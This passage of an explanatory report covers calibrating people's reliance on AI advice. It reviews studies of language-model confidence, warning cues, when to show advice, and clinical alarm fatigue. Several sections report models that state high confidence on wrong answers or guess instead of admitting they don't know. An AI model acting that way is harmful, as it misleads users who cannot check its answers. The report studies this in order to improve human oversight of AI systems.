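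In that experiment, the errors were in the overall level of confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied what happens when confidence is high on wrong answers and low on right ones. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered alone before seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was right on ten puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low.

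Fregosi and colleagues call a piece of advice "calibrated" if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. This is closer to discrimination, since calibration is a property of many answers together. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where its confidence matched its correctness, but by only two points on the seven where it didn't.

Both kinds of mismatch did harm. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer were more likely to give it up if the AI's confidence was high, though most kept it. When the AI was right, most people who had started with the wrong answer switched if its confidence was high but kept their answer if it was low. Low confidence in a correct answer therefore removed much of the benefit of having an AI. The size of these effects is less certain than their direction, because the two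 sets contained different puzzles and everyone saw them in the same order.

Warmsley and colleagues tested an image-labeling system that asked people for help when its confidence was low. Sixteen engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, each worked through two sets of 50 pictures with a classifier that was right 80% of the time. In one session, the classifier's confidence was the probability it computed for its chosen label. In the other, the confidence came from a separate network that the researchers had trained to output 1 for correct labels and 0 for incorrect ones. Participants had five seconds to decide whether to label a picture themselves.

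In the first round, with eight people, the learned error predictor cut the errors that people let through from 4.75 per session to 2.37. People also took over less often when the classifier was right, 4.1 times instead of 9.4. The combined accuracy of person and machine rose from 90% to 95%, and reported trust was 34% higher. A second round, with eight other people and a different rule for requesting help, gave similar results.

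With about ten errors per session, these figures mean that people stepped in on roughly 76% of the errors and 10% of the correct labels, close to the rates for the detector in the worked example. With the learned predictor, they missed fewer errors and stepped in on fewer correct labels, although the classifier itself was no more accurate. But the participants all had experience with AI, and the pictures were clear enough for a person to label at a glance. Better requests for help may be less useful when the user can't easily tell the right answer.

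### How well current language models do

Recent results range from very good to worse than useless, depending on the model and the task. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

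The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence would average 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

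Models are more overconfident on harder questions. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the first models tested in early 2025 had calibration errors above 80 points. In November 2026, the three most accurate models listed had errors of 39, 20 and 51 points. Some of that improvement comes automatically from higher accuracy. If a model always reported 94% confidence, raising its accuracy from 5% to 55% would cut its error from 89 to 39 points, and the most accurate model listed had that same final accuracy and error. The second most accurate was right 47% of the time with an error of 20 points, which accuracy alone can't explain.

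Declining to answer is another way for a model to signal doubt. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of saying that it didn't know. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (68%), but its net score of 46, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, implies that it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered. Its rate was therefore roughly 70%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, so a user who can't check the answers might prefer it to Claude Fable 5.1.

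The models rank differently on other tasks. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the person who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% and 0.4% of answers. The figure was just over 3% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43%, while its accuracy was 5%.

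Reliable confidence on general questions is weak evidence that a model's confidence will be reliable on a particular task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging a writer's age from a passage. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on the wrong answers, so sending only the low-confidence answers to a person for review would not have singled out their errors. One of the six models could describe its own mistake at length, yet was the least accurate and most confident when it judged the passages blind.

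### What training does to confidence

Language models often become worse calibrated as developers turn them into assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13. Putting the questions in a chat format added almost three more points of calibration error. In the worst case, Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 49% to 58% while calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

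Part of the chat effect comes from who appears to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented an answer as the model's own, the model's confidence in it was 16 to 27 points higher on average than when they presented the same answer as the user's. An easy partial remedy may be to show the model its answer as if the user had written it and then ask for its confidence.

Xie and colleagues attribute the damage to calibration to what each kind of training rewards. Training a model to predict text favours calibration because the model does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well, so even a small advantage can push a model towards near-certainty. Preference training has a similar effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form, uses pairs of responses and rewards the model for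 widening the gap between the better one and the worse.

Xie and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, raised its average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 and cut its calibration error from 0.16 to 0.03. More reinforcement learning left the average AUROC at 0.81, and DPO lowered it slightly to 0.79. On school mathematics problems, DPO lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.63, although accuracy rose. Average calibration error fell a little with both DPO and further reinforcement learning, which the researchers attributed to the models getting more answers right.

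The experiment shows that supervised training can correct a model's confidence and that preference training can weaken discrimination. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning or DPO made this model's calibration worse. All the training used the same kinds of task as the tests, so there is little evidence of how the corrected model would do on other kinds.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that models become more overconfident in mathematics as they are trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The cause may be the scoring more than reinforcement learning itself. Most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, so a model loses no points by guessing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*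 (2026) finds that small models rewarded only for correct answers became the most overconfident, while those with a reward based on the Brier score were well calibrated.

Better calibration doesn't always bring better discrimination. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a training method that improves calibration on unfamiliar questions, but some other methods were slightly better at picking out the failures. Those methods might be better for a triggered cue if the designer can correct their scores afterwards.

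### Unfamiliar inputs and confident errors

An error predictor learns from cases that someone has already labeled, so it is least reliable on cases unlike them. In the financial-text experiment, the best detector on familiar material had an AUROC of 0.92, but this fell to 0.63 on news articles and 0.62 on tweets. Another detector scored lower on familiar material (0.80) but higher on news articles (0.69) and tweets (0.72), so a designer who compared them only on familiar material would have chosen the detector that did worse on news and tweets.

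Agreement among repeated answers was also a less dependable sign of accuracy on the unfamiliar texts, where users would need it most. Accuracy still rose with agreement at low and middle levels, but the answers with the highest agreement were less reliable than those with somewhat less. In the study of computer code, an error predictor's score for one model fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the programming language changed. A variant that used only the parts of the model's internal activity that causally affected its answers fell only to 0.73, but it had no such advantage on a second model.

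Warning thresholds don't transfer well between different sets of questions. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) set thresholds on one set of questions and applied them to another. Only three of the methods it tested stayed close to the intended error rate regardless of which set was used to choose the threshold. A cue tuned on trivia may therefore appear far too often, or almost never, on mathematics questions.

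Even within one kind of task, a system may give most of its errors the same high confidence as its correct answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models 41 questions, three times each, about a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder included irrelevant files, the models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80 or more out of 100, and only 9% a confidence below 50. However, the automatic grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, and a provisional correction lowers the 72% to about 50%.

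Sánchez's original counts for two of the models show what would have happened if a system had warned users whenever confidence was below 90:

| Model | Answers with a stated confidence | Warnings | Warnings justified | Errors without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 123 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 118 | 37 | 14 | 9 |

Four of the five warnings for GPT-5.6-sol are correct, but they catch only four of 26 errors. A user would have good reason to believe each warning but very little reason to believe an answer without one. The warnings for Fable 5 are wrong more often than right, yet they catch 14 of 23 errors. A designer who compared the two cues only by how often their warnings were correct would choose the one for GPT-5.6-sol, which misses 22 of the 26 errors.

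Changing the threshold on the same score can't fix this, because lowering it removes warnings and raising it enough to catch the remaining errors flags almost every answer. The system needs other evidence, such as a sensor, a source document or another model. Sánchez's results suggest that another model would help only partly, since the six models, each from a different company, tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between their results was 0.43 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), or 0.21 after the provisional correction. Comparing two models produces no warning when both give the same wrong answer.

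## Deciding when a cue is worth giving

A warning about the AI is useful only if it changes what the user does and the change makes success more likely. Even an accurate warning doesn't help someone who was already going to do the task by hand. So the system has to estimate the user's chance of success as well as its own, and how likely the user is to rely on the AI with and without the warning.

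### The expected gain from a cue

Let p be the AI's chance of getting the present task right, h the user's chance of getting it right by hand, and r the probability that the user relies on the AI. The chance that the task turns out right is then:

Joint success = r × p + (1 − r) × h

If a warning lowers reliance from r₀ to r₁, joint success changes by:

Gain = (r₀ − r₁) × (h − p)

The first bracket is the change in the user's behaviour, and the second is the user's advantage over the AI. If either is zero, the warning achieves nothing.

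A user might succeed alone with probability h = 0.8 and the AI with probability p = 0.5, much like the drone's inspector in a storm. Without a warning, the user relies on the AI with probability 0.9, so joint success is 0.53. A warning that lowers reliance to 0.4 raises joint success to 0.68, a gain of 0.15, or three more successes per 20 tasks on average.

If the system has misjudged the situation and p is really 0.9, the same warning lowers joint success from 0.89 to 0.84, a loss of 0.05. That loss is a third of the gain, so the warnings break even if the system's low estimate of p is right only one time in four and the true value is 0.9 the rest of the time.

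That calculation ignores the time interruptions take. To include it, the designer has to put it in the same units as the gain. If a failure takes 60 seconds to fix, a gain of 0.15 saves nine seconds on average, which justifies a five-second interruption. But the low estimate of p now has to be right two times in three for the warnings to save as much time as they take. For a user whose reliance would fall only from 0.3 to 0.2, the warning saves less than two seconds, so it isn't worth giving even when the estimate is correct.

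The formula also covers cues that encourage reliance, since both brackets are then negative and the gain is positive. In Okamura's drone figures, people beat the inspector by 29 percentage points in the storm, so a warning that lowered reliance by 0.5 would add 14.5 points to joint success. The inspector led by only five points in clear weather, where a message that raised reliance by 0.5 would add 2.5 points. Many interruptions that are worthwhile in the storm would therefore not be worthwhile in clear weather.

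The rule can overestimate the gain from a warning if h is the user's average chance of success. People tend to hand over the tasks they find hard, so a warning sends back tasks on which their chance of success may be well below that average. Like Okamura and Yamada's test, the rule also leaves out users who check the AI's result.

### Pred-RC: predicting the effect of a cue

Okamura and Yamada's program gives a cue after a run of doubtful choices, without estimating whether the cue will affect the next one. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, make that estimate the centre of their method, Pred-RC. For each task, it works as follows:

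1. A model trained on other people's choices predicts the probability that this user will give the task to the AI, once assuming a cue and once assuming none. It takes account of the user's earlier tasks, choices and cues.
2. The program estimates p, the AI's chance of success at this task.
3. It calculates how far each predicted reliance is from p.
4. It gives the cue if the cue brings reliance closer to p by at least a set threshold.

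The cue is the AI's confidence in its answer, so it can raise or lower reliance. In one session, the AI's chance of success was 85.4%, and the model predicted a 65.7% chance that the user would choose the AI with the cue and a 34.9% chance without it. Showing the cue would therefore narrow the gap between the user's chance of choosing the AI and the AI's chance of success by 30.8 points, from 50.5 to 19.7. The program showed the cue, and the user chose the AI, which was right.

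The inequality in the article's formula is reversed, so the program gives a cue when the improvement is *below* the threshold. This must be a mistake, because according to the text a higher threshold leaves out more cues, and with a threshold of zero the printed formula would have withheld the cue in the example.

The method had failed with the same user one task earlier. The user had stopped using the AI after watching it get three answers wrong, but the model predicted reliance of about 96% with or without a cue. The program therefore gave no cue, and the user did the task by hand, though the AI would have got it right. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the model had learned to associate that kind of picture with high reliance and gave too little weight to the user's recent experience.

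Their experiment used CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of characters that websites use to tell people from programs. Each participant worked through 60 pictures, choosing for each one whether to type the characters or leave them to the AI. The pictures came from four collections. The AI was right on 90% of one, 60% of another and none of the pictures in the other two, which it had not seen in training. The researchers mixed the collections so that the AI was right half the time overall.

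To train the model, the researchers collected choices from 151 people who received cues at random, on anywhere from none to all of the pictures. The model learned to predict these choices with 82% accuracy. Another 52 people then did the task with Pred-RC choosing when to give cues. The researchers scored both groups on how well people's decisions to use the AI matched the pictures it could solve.

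Scores fell as cues became rarer when their timing was random, but changed little when Pred-RC set the timing. This interaction between timing and number of cues was statistically significant (F(1,199) = 7.31, p = 0.007) but small, accounting for about 3.5% of the variation that the other factors did not explain.

Giving a comparison group the same number of cues at random moments is a demanding and useful test because it shows whether the choice of moment helps, which a comparison with a group that gets no cues cannot show. But here the random group was the earlier training group, so the researchers did not assign people to the two conditions by chance. Differences between the two sets of volunteers could account for part of the result.

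### Why reliance should not simply match p

Pred-RC is designed to bring the probability that a user relies on the AI close to the AI's probability of success. This extends calibration from beliefs, where it makes sense, to behaviour. A user who correctly believes that the AI is right 70% of the time shouldn't necessarily rely on it 70% of the time.

Joint success is linear in r, so the best r is 1 if p is above h and 0 if p is below h. With p = 0.7 and h = 0.5, relying on the AI every time gives 70% joint success, while relying on it 70% of the time gives 64%. If this user's reliance is 0.9 and a cue would lower it to 0.7, Pred-RC favours the cue because reliance would then equal p, even though joint success would fall from 68% to 64%.

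A cue can also improve calibration while lowering joint success. With p = 0.7 and h = 0.95, raising reliance from 0.5 to 0.7 would match p exactly but lower joint success by five percentage points.

Under the expected-gain rule, the cue in Fukuchi and Yamada's own example has little value, although it looks highly valuable as calibration in their analysis. People who typed the characters themselves were right 84.4% of the time. If that rate held for the picture in the example, the cue would raise joint success by 0.308 × (0.854 − 0.844), or about 0.003, which would prevent roughly one failure in 325 tasks.

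Matching the rate of reliance to the AI's accuracy makes more sense if the user can tell which tasks the AI will get right. If the AI will get 70% of the tasks right, the ideal user hands over exactly those tasks. But a user could also hand over 70% and choose the wrong ones, so a match between the two rates is weak evidence that the user's trust is well calibrated.

The two goals agree when p is close to 0 or 1, because matching p then means relying on the AI almost never or almost always. In the CAPTCHA experiment, the estimates of p clustered at those extremes, so the results don't show how well Pred-RC would work for intermediate values of p. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that leaving out the user's ability is an important limitation. But their model predicts reliance with and without a cue, and the expected-gain rule needs those two values for r₀ and r₁, so a designer could keep the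 model and replace the matching test with that rule.

The second bracket of the rule matters more when a system is good at influencing people. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, built a program for a simulated stock market that predicts how 512 combinations of explanations would affect a user's next order, then shows the combination that should bring the order closest to the one the AI favours. In a period when the AI's price predictions were right 75% of the time, the program's users followed the AI's suggestions more closely and generally made more money than people who saw only the explanations for its most likely prediction. In another period the AI was right a third of the time, no better than chance with three possible answers, and the program's users did worse than people who saw every explanation. The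 program had no way to reduce its influence when the AI became unreliable.

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes a system that gives advice only if it estimates at least a 0.5 probability that the person will accept it. The system also applies a penalty each time the final decision differs from the person's own. But a fixed cut-off of 0.5 ignores the stakes. A warning about a fatal drug interaction may still be worth giving even if only one user in five would heed it.

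### A larger test of timing

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports a stronger test of timing, which randomly assigned 1,096 people to five groups. Each person read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would break the terms of their pretrial release. After making this estimate, some participants saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own.

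One group never saw the algorithm's estimate, another always saw it, and a third saw it at random. The fourth group saw it when a program trained on 6,250 earlier estimates predicted that the algorithm would be closer to the truth than the person. For the fifth group, the researchers used the known outcomes to show the estimate exactly when the algorithm was closer, which no real system could do.

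| When people saw advice | Right decision to show or withhold it | Accuracy score | Influence of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | – |
| At random moments | 58.4% | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| When the program judged it useful | 74.1% | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Whenever the algorithm was closer | 100% | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The accuracy score is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better. Influence measures how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it. Someone who first estimated 20%, saw advice of 60% and settled on 50% would have an influence score of 0.75.

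The group shown advice on random cases did worse than the group that always saw it, so showing less advice did not help by itself. The program showed advice on 37% of cases, and its group did better than both because of when it showed the advice. It had an advantage over Pred-RC because it had the person's own answer before deciding whether to show advice, and could compare that answer directly with the algorithm's.

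Compared with constant advice, the program's timing reduced the share of law-abiding defendants whom people rated as high-risk from 38% to 23%, but it raised the share of violators whom they rated as low-risk from 42% to 51%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each mistake does, which an average score does not account for.

People also gave advice much more weight when they saw it less often. In the random group, those who received more advice tended to give it less weight (a correlation of −0.29). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to constant advice. The random group gave its advice more than twice the weight that the constant-advice group did but made less accurate estimates, so a cue can strongly influence users without helping them much.

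### Alarm fatigue

Every cue can also affect how users respond to later ones. Alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue, is the decline in people's response to warnings when they get too many. It has at least two possible causes. In the "cry wolf" effect, people learn from false alarms that the warnings are unreliable. In habituation, their response to a repeated signal fades even if the signal is accurate. Reducing false alarms would help with the cry-wolf effect, but countering habituation may require giving fewer warnings overall or varying them more.

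Applying the expected-gain rule to one task at a time leaves out this loss. If each unneeded warning makes later ones 5% less effective, and ten justified warnings worth 0.15 each are still to come, an unneeded warning now would lose 0.05 × 10 × 0.15, or 0.075, in later successes. That is more than the 0.05 that the mistaken warning in the earlier example lost immediately.

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on the size of the effect because their computers record both the alerts and the responses. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards et al., 2017) covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. They received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and over 300,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about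 19% of the reminders. Overall, the clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats.

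A drop of 30% for each extra reminder is steep enough for more reminders to produce fewer accepted ones. If a clinician who gets one reminder per visit accepts 30% of them, the figures would be:

| Reminders per visit | Chance of accepting each | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.36 |

By these figures, a fourth reminder does more harm than good, and the typical clinician in the study was already getting 3.2 per visit. The calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. But the study compared clinicians with one another, so some of the difference in acceptance may come from their patients or working habits. Many of the rejected reminders may also have been irrelevant, so rejecting them was not always a mistake.

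Ancker and colleagues found no sign of habituation in the same data. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no pattern of decline over the following months. But they cite a study of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so habituation may depend on the alert. Clinicians may also reject a repeated reminder either because they are tired of it or because they have already considered it and decided against it.

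Emergency department staff prioritise the most serious alarms. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 monitor alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. About 85% were technical alarms caused by faults such as a loose sensor. In the two busier departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average.

Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. The median rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour when the alarm was high-severity, and for about every five extra when it was low-severity. These delays are modest, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were false. In interviews, some staff said that frequent alarms delayed their response, and one nurse compared them to the boy who cried wolf.

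### Reducing alarm fatigue

The most direct remedy is to remove alarms that call for no action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care call for action. Johansson and colleagues cite studies in which hospitals adjusted alarm thresholds and prepared patients' skin for better electrode contact, which cut heart-monitor alarms by 9% to 50%. Better contact removes false alarms without the risk of missing emergencies that comes with looser thresholds.

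Waiting briefly before sounding an alarm can also prevent many alarms. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. A monitor that waited half a minute would have stayed silent for almost all of these, but would have sounded every genuine alarm half a minute late. Okamura and Yamada's program makes a similar trade-off when it waits for a second doubtful choice. Waiting is reasonable for potholes, but half a minute may be too long for a baby short of oxygen.

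The results from New York suggest that repeated reminders could also be reduced. A system could record that a clinician has rejected a reminder for a patient and withhold it until something relevant changes. Similarly, an AI system could stop repeating a warning about its reliability once a user has read and deliberately overruled it, unless that reliability falls further.

When a cue appears during a task matters too. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Users will probably pay more attention to a cue that appears as they are about to make the relevant choice.

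*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reviews three further proposals: ranking alerts by severity, requiring clinicians to give a reason before overriding a serious one, and using machine learning to suppress alerts based on how each prescriber usually responds. Single-site studies have found each feasible.

Learned suppression, which hides the kinds of alerts a doctor tends to ignore, will remove useless alerts but also important ones that the doctor wrongly ignores. In the expected-gain rule, it accounts only for whether the alert changes behaviour (r₀ − r₁), not whether the change would help (h − p). When the change would help but the alert rarely produces it, it may be better to change the alert's wording, timing or form than to hide it.

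## Warning a user at the moment of over-reliance

A well-timed warning can still fail if the user doesn't notice it, doesn't understand it or can't tell what to do about it. Okamura and Yamada compared four kinds of warning in their first drone experiment, published in *PLOS ONE* in 2020. In the same experiment, a constant gauge did little to stop people relying on the automatic inspector in a storm.

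### The first drone experiment

The researchers recruited 194 people online, aged 20 to 69, and asked them to fly a simulated drone along a road and inspect 22 checkpoints within eight and a half minutes. At each checkpoint, participants chose "Auto" or "Manual". "Auto" showed the automatic inspector's verdict and a picture of the road for three seconds. "Manual" showed only the picture, and the participant reported whether it contained a pothole. Participants never learned whether an answer was right, because a real drone would have no way to check.

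The instructions described the automatic inspector as very reliable, though sensitive to weather and sunshine. After three practice inspections, participants had six checkpoints in clear weather. Then a thunderstorm darkened the scene, and the inspector's reliability fell from 90% to 50%. A gauge in the bottom left corner of the screen showed the drop.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. Everyone had the gauge. One group had nothing else, and the other four also received a cue when the program detected over-trust:

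- a red warning triangle, pointing down
- a tone that fell from 400 to 250 hertz
- a text balloon with the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea"
- an animated drone with cartoon eyes and an unhappy face

The tone played once, and the other cues stayed beside the "Auto" button for two seconds. The cues came just after the participant clicked, so they could probably influence only later inspections. None of them indicated how reliable the inspector was.

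### What the warnings changed

The results cover the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. The researchers compared the first six checkpoints, in clear weather, with the 10th to 15th, in the storm. The manual rate is the share of inspections that people did themselves.

| Cue | People | Manual rate, clear | Manual rate, storm | d′, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
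| Warning triangle | 18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Falling tone | 22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Sentence | 29 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Drone face | 19 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

People who had only the gauge did slightly more inspections by hand in the storm than in clear weather, but the increase could have been chance (p = 0.28). All four groups with cues did significantly more by hand in the storm. In comparisons between groups during the storm, however, only the sentence group had a significantly higher manual rate than the gauge-only group. It also did significantly more by hand than the group that saw the drone's face. The experiment was too small to establish that the triangle, the tone or the face was better than no cue, or that the sentence was better than the triangle or the tone.

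The sentence group changed the most but saw the fewest warnings. Its cue rates for the ninth to 15th checkpoints add up to about 2.3 warnings per person, compared with 3.6 to 4.4 in the other groups, because people who switch to manual inspection stop triggering the cue. By the 15th checkpoint, only 7% of the sentence group triggered a warning, compared with 50% to 63% in the other groups.

The evidence on performance is weaker than the evidence on choices. The sentence group had a significantly higher d′ than the group without cues (p = 0.04), but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups (p = 0.18). The accuracy figures are still about what the manual rates would lead one to expect. People who inspected by hand in the storm were right 86% of the time, so for a manual rate m:

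Expected accuracy = m × 0.86 + (1 − m) × 0.50

This gives 58% for the group without cues and 73% for the sentence group, close to the measured 60% and 72%. The groups were small and each person gave only six answers, so a real gain of 12 points could easily fall short of statistical significance. Inspecting every picture by hand would have raised the sentence group's expected accuracy further, to 86%.

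### Why the gauge had so little effect

Okamura and Yamada explain the result with a model in which people perceive a change, understand it, predict its consequences and then adapt. They suspect that people who had only the gauge did not get past the first stage. To use the gauge, a participant had to notice the drop, estimate their own chance of spotting a pothole in the dark, compare it with the inspector's chance and then press a different button. The gauge showed only the inspector's chance. The program behind the cues had already made the comparison, and the sentence gave participants the result.

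The gauge was also poorly placed. It was in a corner of the screen, while the cues appeared next to the button that participants had just pressed. Warnings work best close to the hazard in both time and space, according to *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, a research review by Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002). A permanent display has the further disadvantage that a warning may lose its power to draw attention after long exposure, whereas a sudden change draws people's attention whether they intend to look or not, according to *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*.

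After six good results in a row, people in the first experiment may also have pressed "Auto" out of habit, without looking at the gauge. In a later experiment by Okamura, people who had only the gauge did 46% of inspections by hand when the session began in a storm, but 28% when the storm followed clear weather.

All five groups had the gauge, so the experiment can't show that it was useless. Without it, people might have relied on the inspector even more. The sentence may also have worked partly by making people look at the gauge, in which case it would be less effective without the gauge.

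Other studies of constant displays have had mixed results. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of melanoma and a score for how reliable that estimate was. They found no evidence that people's trust became better calibrated as they worked through the cases. Some participants had learned beforehand that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the AI's estimate, but this had inconsistent effects. Because everyone saw the reliability scores, the experiment can't show what difference the scores made.

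On the other hand, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that when an AI displayed low confidence, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer over a diagnosis. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow its advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that these figures described the advice the user was considering, while the drone's gauge showed general reliability and changed only once.

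### What a warning has to do

Wogalter and colleagues describe warnings as passing through several stages. A person has to notice the message, understand it, believe it and feel motivated to act. Large print, colour and flashing lights help a warning get noticed, and the review cites studies in which conspicuous warnings were also better understood and more often obeyed. For the wording, it recommends a message with four parts:

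1. a signal word, such as "Warning"
2. the hazard
3. the consequences of ignoring it
4. what to do instead

A full warning for the drone might read: "Warning: the automatic inspector is wrong half the time in this storm. It may miss potholes. Inspect the picture yourself." Okamura and Yamada's sentence had no signal word, did not explain what was wrong and gave no instruction. But Wogalter and colleagues allow designers to omit any part that the rest of the message makes obvious. The screen had only two buttons, so expressing doubt about one implied that the user should choose the other. The same sentence under a chatbot's answer would be much less useful, because the user would have to guess whether to rephrase the question, check a source or give up.

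Following the drone's warning was also easy, since a manual inspection took only about five seconds longer. Ding and colleagues' chatbot asked over-trusting users to verify its output, which can take far more work. That warning alone rarely changed the program's estimate of their trust.

The triangle was easy to see but didn't convey much. Wogalter and colleagues found that pictures communicate simple, concrete ideas better than abstract ones. "You are more likely than the machine to be right about this picture" is an abstract idea, and in a thunderstorm a red triangle could also refer to the weather or the flight. Okamura and Yamada conclude that a cue should be noticeable and point the user towards a next action. They attribute the sentence's success to the word "choice", an idea none of the other cues expressed.

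That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. The sentence was the only cue that referred to the choice and the only one that used words. A balloon containing just the word "Warning" would have helped separate the two effects.

Okamura and Yamada suggest that the thunder and the drone's noise partly drowned out the falling tone. People also have to learn what a tone means, as Wogalter and colleagues point out, whereas a spoken or written warning uses language they already know.

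A change of pitch can work well once people have learned its meaning, as an experiment at the University of Western Australia shows. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, had students identify ships through a simulated periscope with advice from an automated system that was right half the time. The system appeared as either a humanlike robot or a camera lens. Its voice was flat for one group and rose or fell at random for another. For a third group, it rose on any part of the advice that was wrong, as if the speaker were unsure.

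The researchers used d′ to measure how well people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. It averaged 4.5 with the meaningful voice, 2.1 with the flat voice and 2.2 with the random one. Changing the system's appearance made no clear difference (3.1 for the robot and 2.9 for the lens). This fits the weak result for the drone's unhappy face, although that face, unlike the robot and lens, was meant to convey something.

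Ideal conditions account for much of the effect's size. The voice signalled doubt every time the advice was wrong and never when it was right, which no real system could do. Students in that group also had to practise telling the two inflections apart before they began. Still, the result suggests a warning can work without words if users already know what it means.

Users will sometimes ignore even a clear warning. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) describes a method for predicting over-trust before it occurs, but leaves open whether a system should simply repeat a cue until the user responds. The triangle group's results aren't encouraging, since its members saw the most warnings and still left 63% of the storm inspections to the machine. Wogalter and colleagues report that changing a warning's content or appearance can reduce habituation, so a second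 warning might work better if it gave a reason or a more explicit instruction.

### Whether detecting over-trust added anything

Of the 194 people who started the drone experiment, 78 steered too far off the route to finish enough inspections. The remaining groups ranged from 18 people in the triangle group to 29 in the sentence group. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not be after 40% of the participants have dropped out.

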